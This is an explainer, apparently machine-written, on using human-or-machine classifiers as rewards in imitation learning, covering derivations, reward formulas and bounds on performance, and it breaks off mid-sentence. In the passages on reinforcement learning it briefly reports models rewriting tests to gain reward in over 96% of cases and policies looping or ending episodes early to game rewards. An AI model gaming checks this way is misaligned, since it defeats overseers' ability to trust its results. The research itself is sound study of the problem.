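# Human-or-machine classifiers as a stand-in for an unobserved objective

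## Learning a goal that shows only in what people do

A human-or-machine classifier is a model that estimates whether a person or a machine produced a given piece of behaviour. Researchers use these classifiers to train machine-learning systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write down or measure, and which can be inferred only from how people do the task. They train the classifier on human examples and the system's output, then reward the system for output that the classifier scores as probably human. The method is a form of imitation learning, which is machine learning from demonstrations. Most papers call it adversarial imitation learning because the classifier and the system train against each other.

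Repairing a faulty computer program is a convenient example because tests can measure part of the goal, which is whether the repaired program gives the right answers. Programmers usually also want a repair that leaves the working code alone and that a colleague can follow. Tests do not measure this, but it shows in the repairs people have made. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with its tests and a fix written by a person. One program had two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's in-place sort, which returns nothing, and it used the exclusive-or symbol where the programmer wanted a power. A model trained to copy human fixes corrected only the second mistake. A model trained only on test results replaced the program with a different one, which was also wrong. A third model,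 whose reward combined the tests with a human-or-machine classifier, corrected both mistakes and kept the rest of the logic. Over 500 test programs, copying produced small but often wrong edits, and test-only training produced wholesale rewrites, which the prompt had not asked for. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones.

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 fixes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests. That figure allows for inconsistency among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. Their reasons for rejecting fixes ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code to not solving the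 problem, so better tests would close some of the gap. The study is a poor guide to current systems because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt without feedback, but it is better evidence that a fix can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer.

### The setting

Other tasks have no tests at all. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, prefers some lanes to others and stays far from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could put exact weights on these factors. They noted that the goal may be easy to state in English (a driver wants "personal happiness", say), but it is difficult to compute from the positions of the cars.

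A situation x is whatever the system has in front of it, such as a faulty program or a stretch of road, and an action y is what it does in response. The true utility U(x, y) is how good that action is for the people concerned, and nobody observes it during training. The only evidence of the goal is the behaviour of a person, the demonstrator, who takes action y in situation x with probability ρ(y | x). The trainer has a finite set of demonstrations, each pairing a situation with the action the demonstrator took there. The system in training is the policy π(y | x), which also gives a probability to each action in each situation. The trainer can sample the policy at will, for example by drawing a thousand attempted fixes for the same faulty program, but can't observe their utilities. In tasks of many steps, each situation depends on the actions before it, and the total utility is the sum over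 the steps.

Imitation learning aims for a policy whose average utility is close to the demonstrator's. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines it this way and does not assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so a policy can meet the standard and still perform badly if the demonstrator does. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one in which the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, and their algorithm reproduced all five.

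### Reinforcement learning and the pull towards a reference model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to obtain a high reward R(x, y), a number that a program can compute for any action. For bug fixing, the reward might be 1 if the fix passes its tests and 0 otherwise. When the true utility can't be measured, the reward is a proxy, a measurable score that the trainer optimises instead.

Language-model researchers mostly use policy-gradient methods. The policy produces several actions for one situation, a program scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the better-scoring actions more probable and the others less so. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses a variant called GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of a group of outputs from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.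 If one fix in four passes its tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing fix gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58, and the update moves the log-probability of each output in proportion to its weight. If all four pass or all four fail, the weights are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The method needs only each output's reward value, so the reward can come from a test suite, a person or another model.

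Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π₀, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. They then maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). An output that had probability 0.02 under the reference and has 0.2 under the policy contributes a logarithm of 2.3, and β sets the price. The policy that maximises this expression exactly gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). An extra reward of β thus multiplies an output's relative odds by about 2.7, and an output to which the reference gives no probability stays at zero.

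If the reference model has learned from human examples, the penalty also keeps the policy somewhat human-like, but this did not prevent tampering when Damani and colleagues tried it on an arithmetic task in which the model could obtain reward by rewriting the tests. The tampering rate stayed above 96% both without a penalty and at the two strengths they tried. They attribute this to the penalty working token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), since an output with rewritten tests can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

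### Four ways to use human evidence

The simplest way to learn from people is to copy their actions. This is called behavioural cloning in robotics and supervised fine-tuning in language modelling. The trainer adjusts the policy to give high probability to what the demonstrator did, by minimising the sum of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) derives this loss by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions under the policy. Copying needs only demonstrations, but they must contain everything the policy is meant to produce. A published fix, for example, rarely includes the reasoning that led to it, so a model meant to reason before it answers can copy the fix but usually has no reasoning to copy.

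*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as the current lane or the distance to the nearest car. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin and training a new policy to do well under those weights. It stops when no weights leave the expert more than a small margin ahead. The final weights may differ from the expert's own, but some policy among those found, or a mixture of them, performs nearly as well as the expert under the true weights. The method needs demonstrations, a list of features that covers what matters, and a real or simulated environment for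 reinforcement learning.

A third kind of evidence is comparison. People choose the better of two outputs for the same situation, and the trainer fits a reward model R to their choices by maximising log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, so an output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi et al., 2025) sets out this objective alongside those of rival approaches. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise R. People need to be able to judge the task but not to do it. However, they have to judge new outputs from the machine, and their judgements become less useful as the policy changes, because it produces outputs unlike those they compared and can find ones that the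 reward model overrates.

A human-or-machine classifier turns demonstrations into a reward. The trainer labels the demonstrator's actions 1 and the policy's actions 0, fits a classifier to tell them apart, and uses its estimate of the probability that an action is human as the reward. Nobody has to judge the actions, since the trainer already knows where each one came from. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs a policy to sample from, enough computing power to train two models, and a classifier that can detect the differences that matter.

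Learning a goal from what people do is attractive largely because examples are easy to find. Cai and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that relatively few tasks have an automatic checker, while many fields without one have plenty of expert answers, such as highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange. Bou and colleagues add that an expert may recognise a good experimental protocol at a glance but be unable to write a scoring rule that captures it.

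### How copied errors compound

The traditional objection to simply copying demonstrations, even when they are plentiful, is that errors compound in tasks with many steps. Suppose a policy has learned to steer by copying a driver who never leaves the lane, and at each step it has a 1% chance of a mistake that puts the car on the verge. No demonstration begins on the verge, so the policy has no example of how to get back; assume that it never does. Its chance of still being in the lane after t steps is 0.99^t, and adding up 1 − 0.99^t over a 100-step drive gives about 37 steps on the verge. If the policy could recover at once, it would spend only one step there on average. For a 10-step drive without recovery, the sum is about half a step. Making the drive ten times longer therefore leads to about seventy times as many steps on the verge, although the policy would look 99% accurate on the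 driver's own recordings in both cases. For a small error rate ε and a drive of H steps, the loss is close to εH²/2.

Abbeel and Ng encountered a version of this problem in a grid world of 128 by 128 squares, where three moves in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. A baseline that repeated the expert's action on squares the expert had visited, and moved at random on all others, needed far more demonstrations than their algorithm to approach the expert's performance. One remedy is to ask the expert to label more situations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, a procedure in which the policy acts, the expert marks the right action in every situation the policy reached, and the trainer refits the policy to the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who is available during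 training. A classifier can also provide a reward in situations the policy has reached, but without the expert. For example, a car that has drifted onto the verge looks unlike the demonstrations, so steering back raises the score.

Foster and colleagues have since shown that the traditional answer is overstated. Copying with the logarithmic loss above, which is the one practitioners use, can need a number of demonstrations that does not depend on the length of the task. Quadratic growth does occur for some forms of copying, and a three-state example attains it. Their result requires a bound on the total reward for the whole task, a policy class that is not too complex to learn, and demonstrator behaviour that the policy can represent. If the total reward can instead grow with every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with the task's length for a demonstrator who always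 acts the same way in the same situation, and can still grow quadratically for one who varies.

Imitation errors can be more severe in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this result as proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the problem, and considers how the demonstrator's data are collected.

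Language is close to the favourable case, because models choose from a finite list of tokens and readers often judge a text once, as a whole. Compounding errors are therefore a weaker argument for classifiers in language than in robotics. They may still matter in practice, where models are imperfect and data is finite. Damani and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops, which they attributed to small errors building up. The missing reasoning is a separate argument for classifiers and does not depend on the length of the task.

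### Where the idea came from

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm already used a classifier under another name, since it chooses the reward weights that best separate the expert from the policies found so far. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples, such as images, and a second learns to tell them from real data, each training against the other. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, connected the two ideas in posts on his AI control blog. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he interpreted Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that recognises the human, and in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he proposed a game between a human, a policy and a classifier that needs no formal test of success. The copies on the Arbital site are undated, but Christiano calls adversarial networks "recently proposed" in the second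 post, which places it in the mid-2010s. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) built a working algorithm on the same connection and reported large gains over comparable methods in imitating complex behaviour in simulated environments.

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tried adversarial training on text with recurrent networks and small pretrained language models. Researchers took up the idea again for large language models in the mid-2020s, once reinforcement learning had become routine in training them. The newer methods differ mainly in what they require besides demonstrations. Fanconi and colleagues need the expert's written reasoning, and Damani and colleagues keep an automatic checker alongside the classifier. Cai and Provilkov, and a year later Bou and colleagues, train on example answers alone.

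## How a human-or-machine classifier becomes a reward

### The training loop

Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. For a task such as bug fixing, one round goes as follows.

1. The trainer samples actions from the current policy, for example several attempted fixes for each faulty program in a batch.
2. The trainer updates the classifier on these actions, with label 0, and on the demonstrator's actions, with label 1.
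3. The classifier scores each of the policy's actions, and a formula turns the score into a reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the actions with higher rewards more probable.

The next round starts with samples from the updated policy. In each round, Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the classifier and then one step on the policy. They limit how far the policy can move because the estimated gradient is noisy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies the same loop to language models. A feature map chosen in advance extracts properties of each answer, and the classifier receives only those properties. The classifier can also be useful without policy training, since a program can draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

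Many trainers also keep some of the policy's older samples to train the classifier. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot-control policies to imitate a stronger model, keeps the latest four batches to avoid overfitting the classifier to one. Christiano gave a different reason in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. If the classifier trains only against the latest policy, the two can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the policy writes too many comments and the classifier learns that comments indicate a machine. The policy then stops writing them, the classifier learns the opposite rule, and the comments come back. Training the classifier against all the earlier policies breaks the cycle.

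### What the ideal classifier computes

Take a single situation, and let p_H(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a and p_A(a) the probability that the policy does. The classifier's output D(a) is its estimate of the probability that a came from the demonstrator. The usual training objective is to minimise the cross-entropy loss

L(D) = −E_{a∼p_H}[log D(a)] − E_{a∼p_A}[log(1 − D(a))].

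A human action that the classifier scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it scores at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the classifier is flexible enough to give every action its own score, the loss splits into a separate term for each action:

−p_H(a) log D(a) − p_A(a) log(1 − D(a)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(a) to zero gives p_H(a)/D(a) = p_A(a)/(1 − D(a)). The term is convex, so the solution is its minimum:

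D*(a) = p_H(a) / (p_H(a) + p_A(a)).

The odds D*/(1 − D*) are therefore the density ratio p_H(a)/p_A(a), and the log-odds are log p_H(a) − log p_A(a). A neural classifier computes the log-odds as its raw output, before the last step converts it to a probability. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats that raw output as an estimate of the log density ratio. The derivation assumes equal numbers of human and machine examples. With k machine examples for every human one, all the log-odds fall by log k.

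Here is an invented example with three kinds of fix for the same bug.

| Fix | Demonstrator | Policy | D* | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line correction | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Correction with a helpful comment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| Correction with debugging output left in | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | +0.69 |

The sloppiest fix gets the highest score because people leave debugging output in twice as often as the policy does. The score measures how much less often the policy takes an action than people do, not how good the action is. *TAD* describes its reward as "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". The reward tracks quality only to the extent that the demonstrators' choices do. If people avoid an action because it is bad, p_H is low, and the reward discourages the action once the policy takes it more often than people do.

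A policy that maximised this one reward without limit would always leave debugging output in. Refitting the classifier prevents that, because the log-odds of leaving it in turn negative once the policy does so more than 10% of the time. The average log-odds over the policy's own actions is −KL(p_A ‖ p_H), and a small policy step against the ideal classifier follows the gradient that reduces this divergence. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) lists the same correspondence. The reward works like a penalty for drifting from a reference model, with the demonstrator as the reference.

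When the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, D* is 1/2 for every action and the log-odds are all zero. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject the classifier as a reward for this reason. A new policy trained on it would receive the same reward for every action. In practice, training stops before the match is exact, so the final classifier's scores usually still vary, but the variation mostly reflects the last policy's errors. The scores for actions that neither the policy nor the demonstrator takes are arbitrary, because those actions never enter the loss.

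### From weighted features to a neural network

Abbeel and Ng used a simpler classifier that compared averages instead of individual actions. They summarised a policy by its feature expectations μ(π), a list of how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average over a run, with later steps counting for slightly less. In each round, they chose the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximised the smallest gap w · (μ_E − μ(π_j)) between the demonstrator's list μ_E and the lists of all the policies so far. Finding these weights is the same problem as fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. They proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

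They also gave a version that needs no support vector machine. It sets w = μ_E − μ̄, where μ̄ is a blend of earlier policies' lists that lies close to the demonstrator's. Each feature's weight is the demonstrator's value minus the blend's, so it again measures how under-represented the feature is in the blend. The weights in their driving simulator mostly made sense. For example, a collision had a weight of −0.08 for the "nice" driver and +0.23 for the "nasty" one. But collisions also had a small positive weight, 0.009, for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The learned reward therefore made collisions slightly desirable, although that driver hit cars out of indifference.

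Matching averages can also produce odd behaviour. A mixture in Abbeel and Ng's sense picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the averages match the demonstrator's. If average following distance were the only feature, a mixture of a tailgater and a driver who stays far back could match somebody who always keeps a moderate distance. Chen, Monfort and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* that many mixtures match the demonstrator's averages and that switching between extremes often imitates poorly in practice.

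Ho and Ermon replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that scores each pair of situation and action, so nobody has to list the right features in advance. (Their labels are the reverse of those used here, so in their paper a high D means "machine" and log D is a cost.) In a task of many steps, p_H and p_A become the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the policy meet each pair. Ho and Ermon showed that training a policy against the ideal classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is the sum of the KL divergences of each from their average. It is zero only if the frequencies are equal, which means the policy acts as the demonstrator does. A few recordings leave out most of what a demonstrator might do, and a policy that matched them exactly could do none of it. Ho and Ermon therefore did not want an exact match to the recordings,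 and a network of limited size helps avoid one because it generalises between similar situations.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The demonstrators were policies they had trained on each task's true reward, so they could score the imitators on the same reward. Each demonstration contributed about 50 situation-action pairs. The results below are for the smallest number of demonstrations on four of the harder tasks. "Linear features" is an algorithm that uses Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards.

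| Task | Demonstrations | Copying | Linear features | Neural classifier | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

The exception was Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, copying scored −11 and the classifier method scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43. With 18 demonstrations, copying scored −4.8 and the classifier method −8.3, while the demonstrator scored −4.1.

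The large gaps between copying and the classifier depend partly on how Ho and Ermon prepared the data. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain that the usual set-up, taken from Ho and Ermon, keeps only one time step in 20 from each recording to make imitation harder. They write that copying is competitive with the full recordings. The classifier method also needs a lot of practice, even though it needs few demonstrations. Training the humanoid took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps each, or 75 million steps. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the practice about tenfold on average by reusing old samples to train both the policy and the classifier. In theory they should have reweighted the old samples to represent the current policy, but they found that training worked well without this.

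### Recovering a reward that can be used elsewhere

A classifier can keep a usable reward if part of its formula is fixed in advance. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the trajectory's reward. Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories and is usually too large to compute.

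An ordinary classifier has to learn the density ratio, which depends on the policy as well as the demonstrator. But the policy's own probability q(τ) is often available. A language model, for instance, can compute the probability it gives to any text. Finn and colleagues therefore put q(τ) into the classifier and leave only R and Z to learn:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The log-odds are now R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Finn and colleagues prove in three steps that training this classifier and a policy against each other is the same as an existing algorithm for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

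- The value of Z that minimises the classification loss is also the estimate of Z that the older algorithm computes. That estimate is an average over human and machine samples, with more weight on samples that were unlikely to come up.
- With that Z, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the parameters of R equals the gradient used to infer the reward.
- A policy that receives the log-odds as its reward maximises the average of R(τ) − log q(τ), since Z is constant during its update. This is the learned reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

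When the policy matches the demonstrator, this classifier also outputs 1/2 everywhere, but R equals log p_H(τ) plus a constant, so it still varies across trajectories. The trainer can extract R from the classifier and keep it. Ho and Ermon's network has no separate part for the policy's probability, so Finn and colleagues say its reward "cannot be recovered".

If we treat each fix in the bug-fix example as a complete behaviour, R would rank the one-line correction first and the fix with debugging output last, log 6 (about 1.8) lower. This order is more sensible than the density ratio's, but it still ranks fixes by frequency. It matches the true utility only if people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, and it places a common bad habit above a rare good one.

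Finn and colleagues reported no experiments. When Fu and colleagues tried the method on whole courses of behaviour, it failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. They attributed this to noisy gradients and a classifier that overfits easily. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, classifies single steps instead. In the basic version, the learned reward for action a in state s converges to log p_H(a | s), which scores each action by how good the demonstrator's behaviour makes it look in that state. This works for imitation, but the reward is tied to the environment in which the demonstrator acted.

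The reason is a long-standing ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. For any function Φ of the state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards, without changing the best policy. This is because the additions cancel along any path except at its two ends. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which version of the reward is the true one. The difference matters when the environment changes. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the demonstrator walked round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. A reward for reaching the goal and a reward for each step of the left-hand route explain this equally well, but only the first is useful once the way round is on the right.

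Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned part of the classifier in two:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward g depends only on the current state, and h absorbs additions of the kind just described. They proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if actions have predictable effects, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment's states satisfy a technical condition on how they connect. In the altered maze, only the policy trained on g reached the goal consistently. In a second test, they trained a four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on g crawled on its hind legs and scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied over from Ho and Ermon's method scored −59.

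The restriction to states worsened imitation on the unaltered half-cheetah task, where the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for the version that also used actions and 988 for a random policy. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the method because the state-only version transfers well but imitates badly, while the version that imitates well fails to transfer. The proof also does not cover goals that depend on how someone acts as well as on the states they reach.

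### Reward formulas and the length of an episode

Researchers use several formulas to turn D into a reward. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) uses D itself, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* uses log D, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −log(1 − D) as its example. *TAD* uses the log-odds, as do Fu and colleagues.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
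|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All four rewards rank actions in the same order, so the best action for a single decision is the same under each. The gaps between actions differ. The reward log D widens the gap between actions that are almost certainly a machine's and those that are merely suspicious, −log(1 − D) widens the gap between convincing actions and very convincing ones, and the log-odds widen both.

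In a task with many steps, the rewards add up, so it matters whether they are positive or negative. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and most implementations give no reward after it ends. A policy can therefore increase its total reward by prolonging the episode if every step's reward is positive, or by ending it early if every step's reward is negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the first problem with two states and a goal. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before continuing to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both cases, so the ideal classifier gives it a score D of 1/2. The final step makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so it gets 2/3. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations, so it gets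 0. Under −log(1 − D), these scores become rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The classifier correctly identifies the step back as non-human, but the lowest reward it can give is 0, and the policy then collects the reward for the first step a second time.

The opposite problem arises with log D when the task is to keep going. Suppose a walking robot imitates the demonstrator perfectly for 1,000 steps, with D at 1/2 throughout. Its total undiscounted reward is −693. A robot that falls over after ten clumsy steps, each with D at 0.1, gets −23.

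These biases can make a classifier look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a policy on the hopping robot with −log(1 − D) as the reward, which gives 0.69 for every step before the robot falls. The policy used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, more than copying achieved. High scores on tasks that reward staying upright are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned what the demonstrator was doing. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* also warns that a constant reward can beat the standard formulas in some environments.

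The log-odds can take either sign, which reduces the reward bias but does not remove it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes rewards of this kind as a remedy. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) supports the idea with an imaginary classifier that gives +R for every action the demonstrator would take and −R for every other, so that going in loops and stopping early would both lose reward. But a real classifier's scores also depend on the policy. At the start of training the policy is easy to recognise and nearly every step has a negative reward, so, as Kostrikov and colleagues observed, policies often learn to end the episode instead of imitating.

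Kostrikov and colleagues add a "finished" state to the end of every recording that ends in success or failure, treat it as repeating forever, and have the classifier score it like any other state. If the demonstrator finishes quickly, the finished state is common in the demonstrations, and a slow policy can gain reward by reaching it sooner. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, with demonstrations from people using virtual-reality controllers. The reward −log(1 − D) without the finished state failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Their full method, which combined the finished state with the log-odds reward, learned the tasks quickly.

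Language-model training mostly avoids this bias if the classifier scores each answer once, as a whole. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect.

### Scoring a demonstration against a policy's answer

Several recent methods for language models train the classifier on pairs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stronger model, the teacher, as the demonstrator and has access only to its text. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the trainer pairs each of them with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. The classifier gives every answer a score s, which can be any number, and the trainer minimises

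−log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(policy's answer)).

The classifier is trained with the same form of loss used to learn from human comparisons, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one in every pair. GRPO then uses the classifier's raw scores for the policy's answers as rewards.

The pairwise score turns out to measure the same thing as the log-odds. Suppose a pair contains answers a and b, one from each side. The odds that a is the demonstrator's are p_H(a)p_A(b) to p_H(b)p_A(a). The ideal classifier sets σ(s(a) − s(b)) to the corresponding probability, which requires

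s(a) − s(b) = log[p_H(a)/p_A(a)] − log[p_H(b)/p_A(b)].

So s is the log density ratio plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the mean. In the bug-fix example, suppose one correction in a pair is a plain one-line fix and the other has debugging output left in. The human wrote the sloppy one in 71% of such pairs, and it still gets the higher score. Pairing therefore does not make the classifier measure quality. It is useful in practice because the classifier only has to compare answers to the same prompt and does not need a common scale for easy and hard prompts.

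The training loop is the same with a pairwise classifier. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, alternates GRPO updates with updates to two pairwise classifiers so that the reward keeps up with the changing policy. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the loss for machine answers from any source, not only the current policy. If they come from another distribution q, the ideal score becomes log[p_H(a)/q(a)] plus a constant, and the reward favours whatever the teacher does more often than q. The choice of machine answers therefore determines which of the teacher's habits are rewarded. At the end of training, if all the machine answers come from a policy that already matches the teacher, every answer to a prompt gets the same score. If they include older, worse answers, the classifier still has a difference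 to detect.

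## When being indistinguishable from the human guarantees equal performance

A classifier's score for a single action can be a poor guide to how good the action is. Comparing averages over all of the policy's actions is more useful. If no available test can distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, and the true utility is one of those tests, then the policy must be about as good as the demonstrator, even though nobody has observed any utilities.

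### The bound

Let F be the set of tests that the classifier can represent. A test f gives every action in every situation a score between 0 and 1. Write E_H[f] for its average on the demonstrator's actions and E_A[f] for its average on the policy's, over the same mix of situations. The distinguishing advantage is

ε = max over f in F of |E_H[f] − E_A[f]|.

ε can be read as measuring how well a guesser can tell human actions from machine ones. A coin toss decides which kind the guesser sees, and the guesser answers "human" with probability f. The guess is right with probability 1/2 + (E_H[f] − E_A[f])/2. If ε is 0.05, the best test in F is right 52.5% of the time.

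Now suppose that the true utility U also runs from 0 to 1 and belongs to F. Then

E_H[U] − E_A[U] ≤ max over f in F of |E_H[f] − E_A[f]| = ε.

The utility U is one of the tests in F, and the policy and the demonstrator differ by at most ε on every test in F. The policy's utility therefore can't be more than ε below the demonstrator's, or more than ε above it. The trainer doesn't have to know which test is the utility, because the same limit applies to all of them.

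If F contains every possible test, ε is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The usual training objectives reduce related quantities. For example, if the KL divergence between the policy and the demonstrator is d, then ε is at most √(d/2) for any F.

### Why the highest-scoring action can be the worst

Suppose a person answers messages with quick, careful or mistaken replies, and a policy has learned to imitate that person fairly well. The numbers in this example are invented.

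| Reply | True utility | Demonstrator | Policy | Ideal classifier D* | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 70% | 75% | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Careful | 1 | 29% | 24.9% | 0.54 | +0.15 |
| Mistaken | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.91 | +2.30 |

The best test accepts careful and mistaken replies and rejects quick ones. It accepts 30% of the demonstrator's replies and 25% of the policy's, so ε is 0.05. The average utility is 0.71 for the demonstrator and 0.699 for the policy, a shortfall of 0.011, well within the bound. But if quick replies were worthless and the other two kinds equally good, the shortfall would be the full 0.05, and a trainer who has never observed the utility can't rule that out.

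Suppose we now freeze the classifier and train the policy to maximise the classifier's score. As with the debugging output in the bug-fix example, the policy learns to always choose the action with the highest density ratio. Here that action is a mistaken reply, so the policy's utility is 0. A test for mistaken replies accepts all of the policy's replies and 1% of the demonstrator's, so ε has risen to 0.99. The bound still holds, but with ε this large it guarantees almost nothing.

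The guarantee covers only policies that the tests can't tell apart from the demonstrator, and a policy that maximises the classifier's score is usually easy to tell apart. Here the frozen classifier gives the always-mistaken policy an average score of 0.91 and the demonstrator's own replies an average of 0.50. The classifier is one of the tests, so a policy that scores much higher than real human actions, as this one does, is no longer imitating the demonstrator and loses the guarantee.

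### Utilities that no single test matches

The utility U rarely equals one of the tests, but the bound weakens only gradually as the two differ. If some test f in F is within δ of U for every action, replacing U with f changes each of the two averages by at most δ, so the shortfall is at most ε + 2δ.

The utility may also be a weighted sum of tests, U = c₀ + c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ. The constant cancels when we subtract one average from the other, and each remaining term contributes at most |cᵢ|ε. The shortfall is therefore at most

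ε · (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

Suppose the classifier sees only the total length of a program and its length without comments, each in thousands of lines. If the utility is the number of comment lines in hundreds, it equals ten times the total length minus ten times the length without comments. The absolute values of the weights add up to 20, so an advantage of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, allows a shortfall of 0.2. This utility is a weighted sum of the tests, but only as a small difference between two large quantities.

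Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, call the smallest possible sum of absolute weights the compatible coefficient. They use it to bound the shortfall in tasks of many steps with a discount of γ per step:

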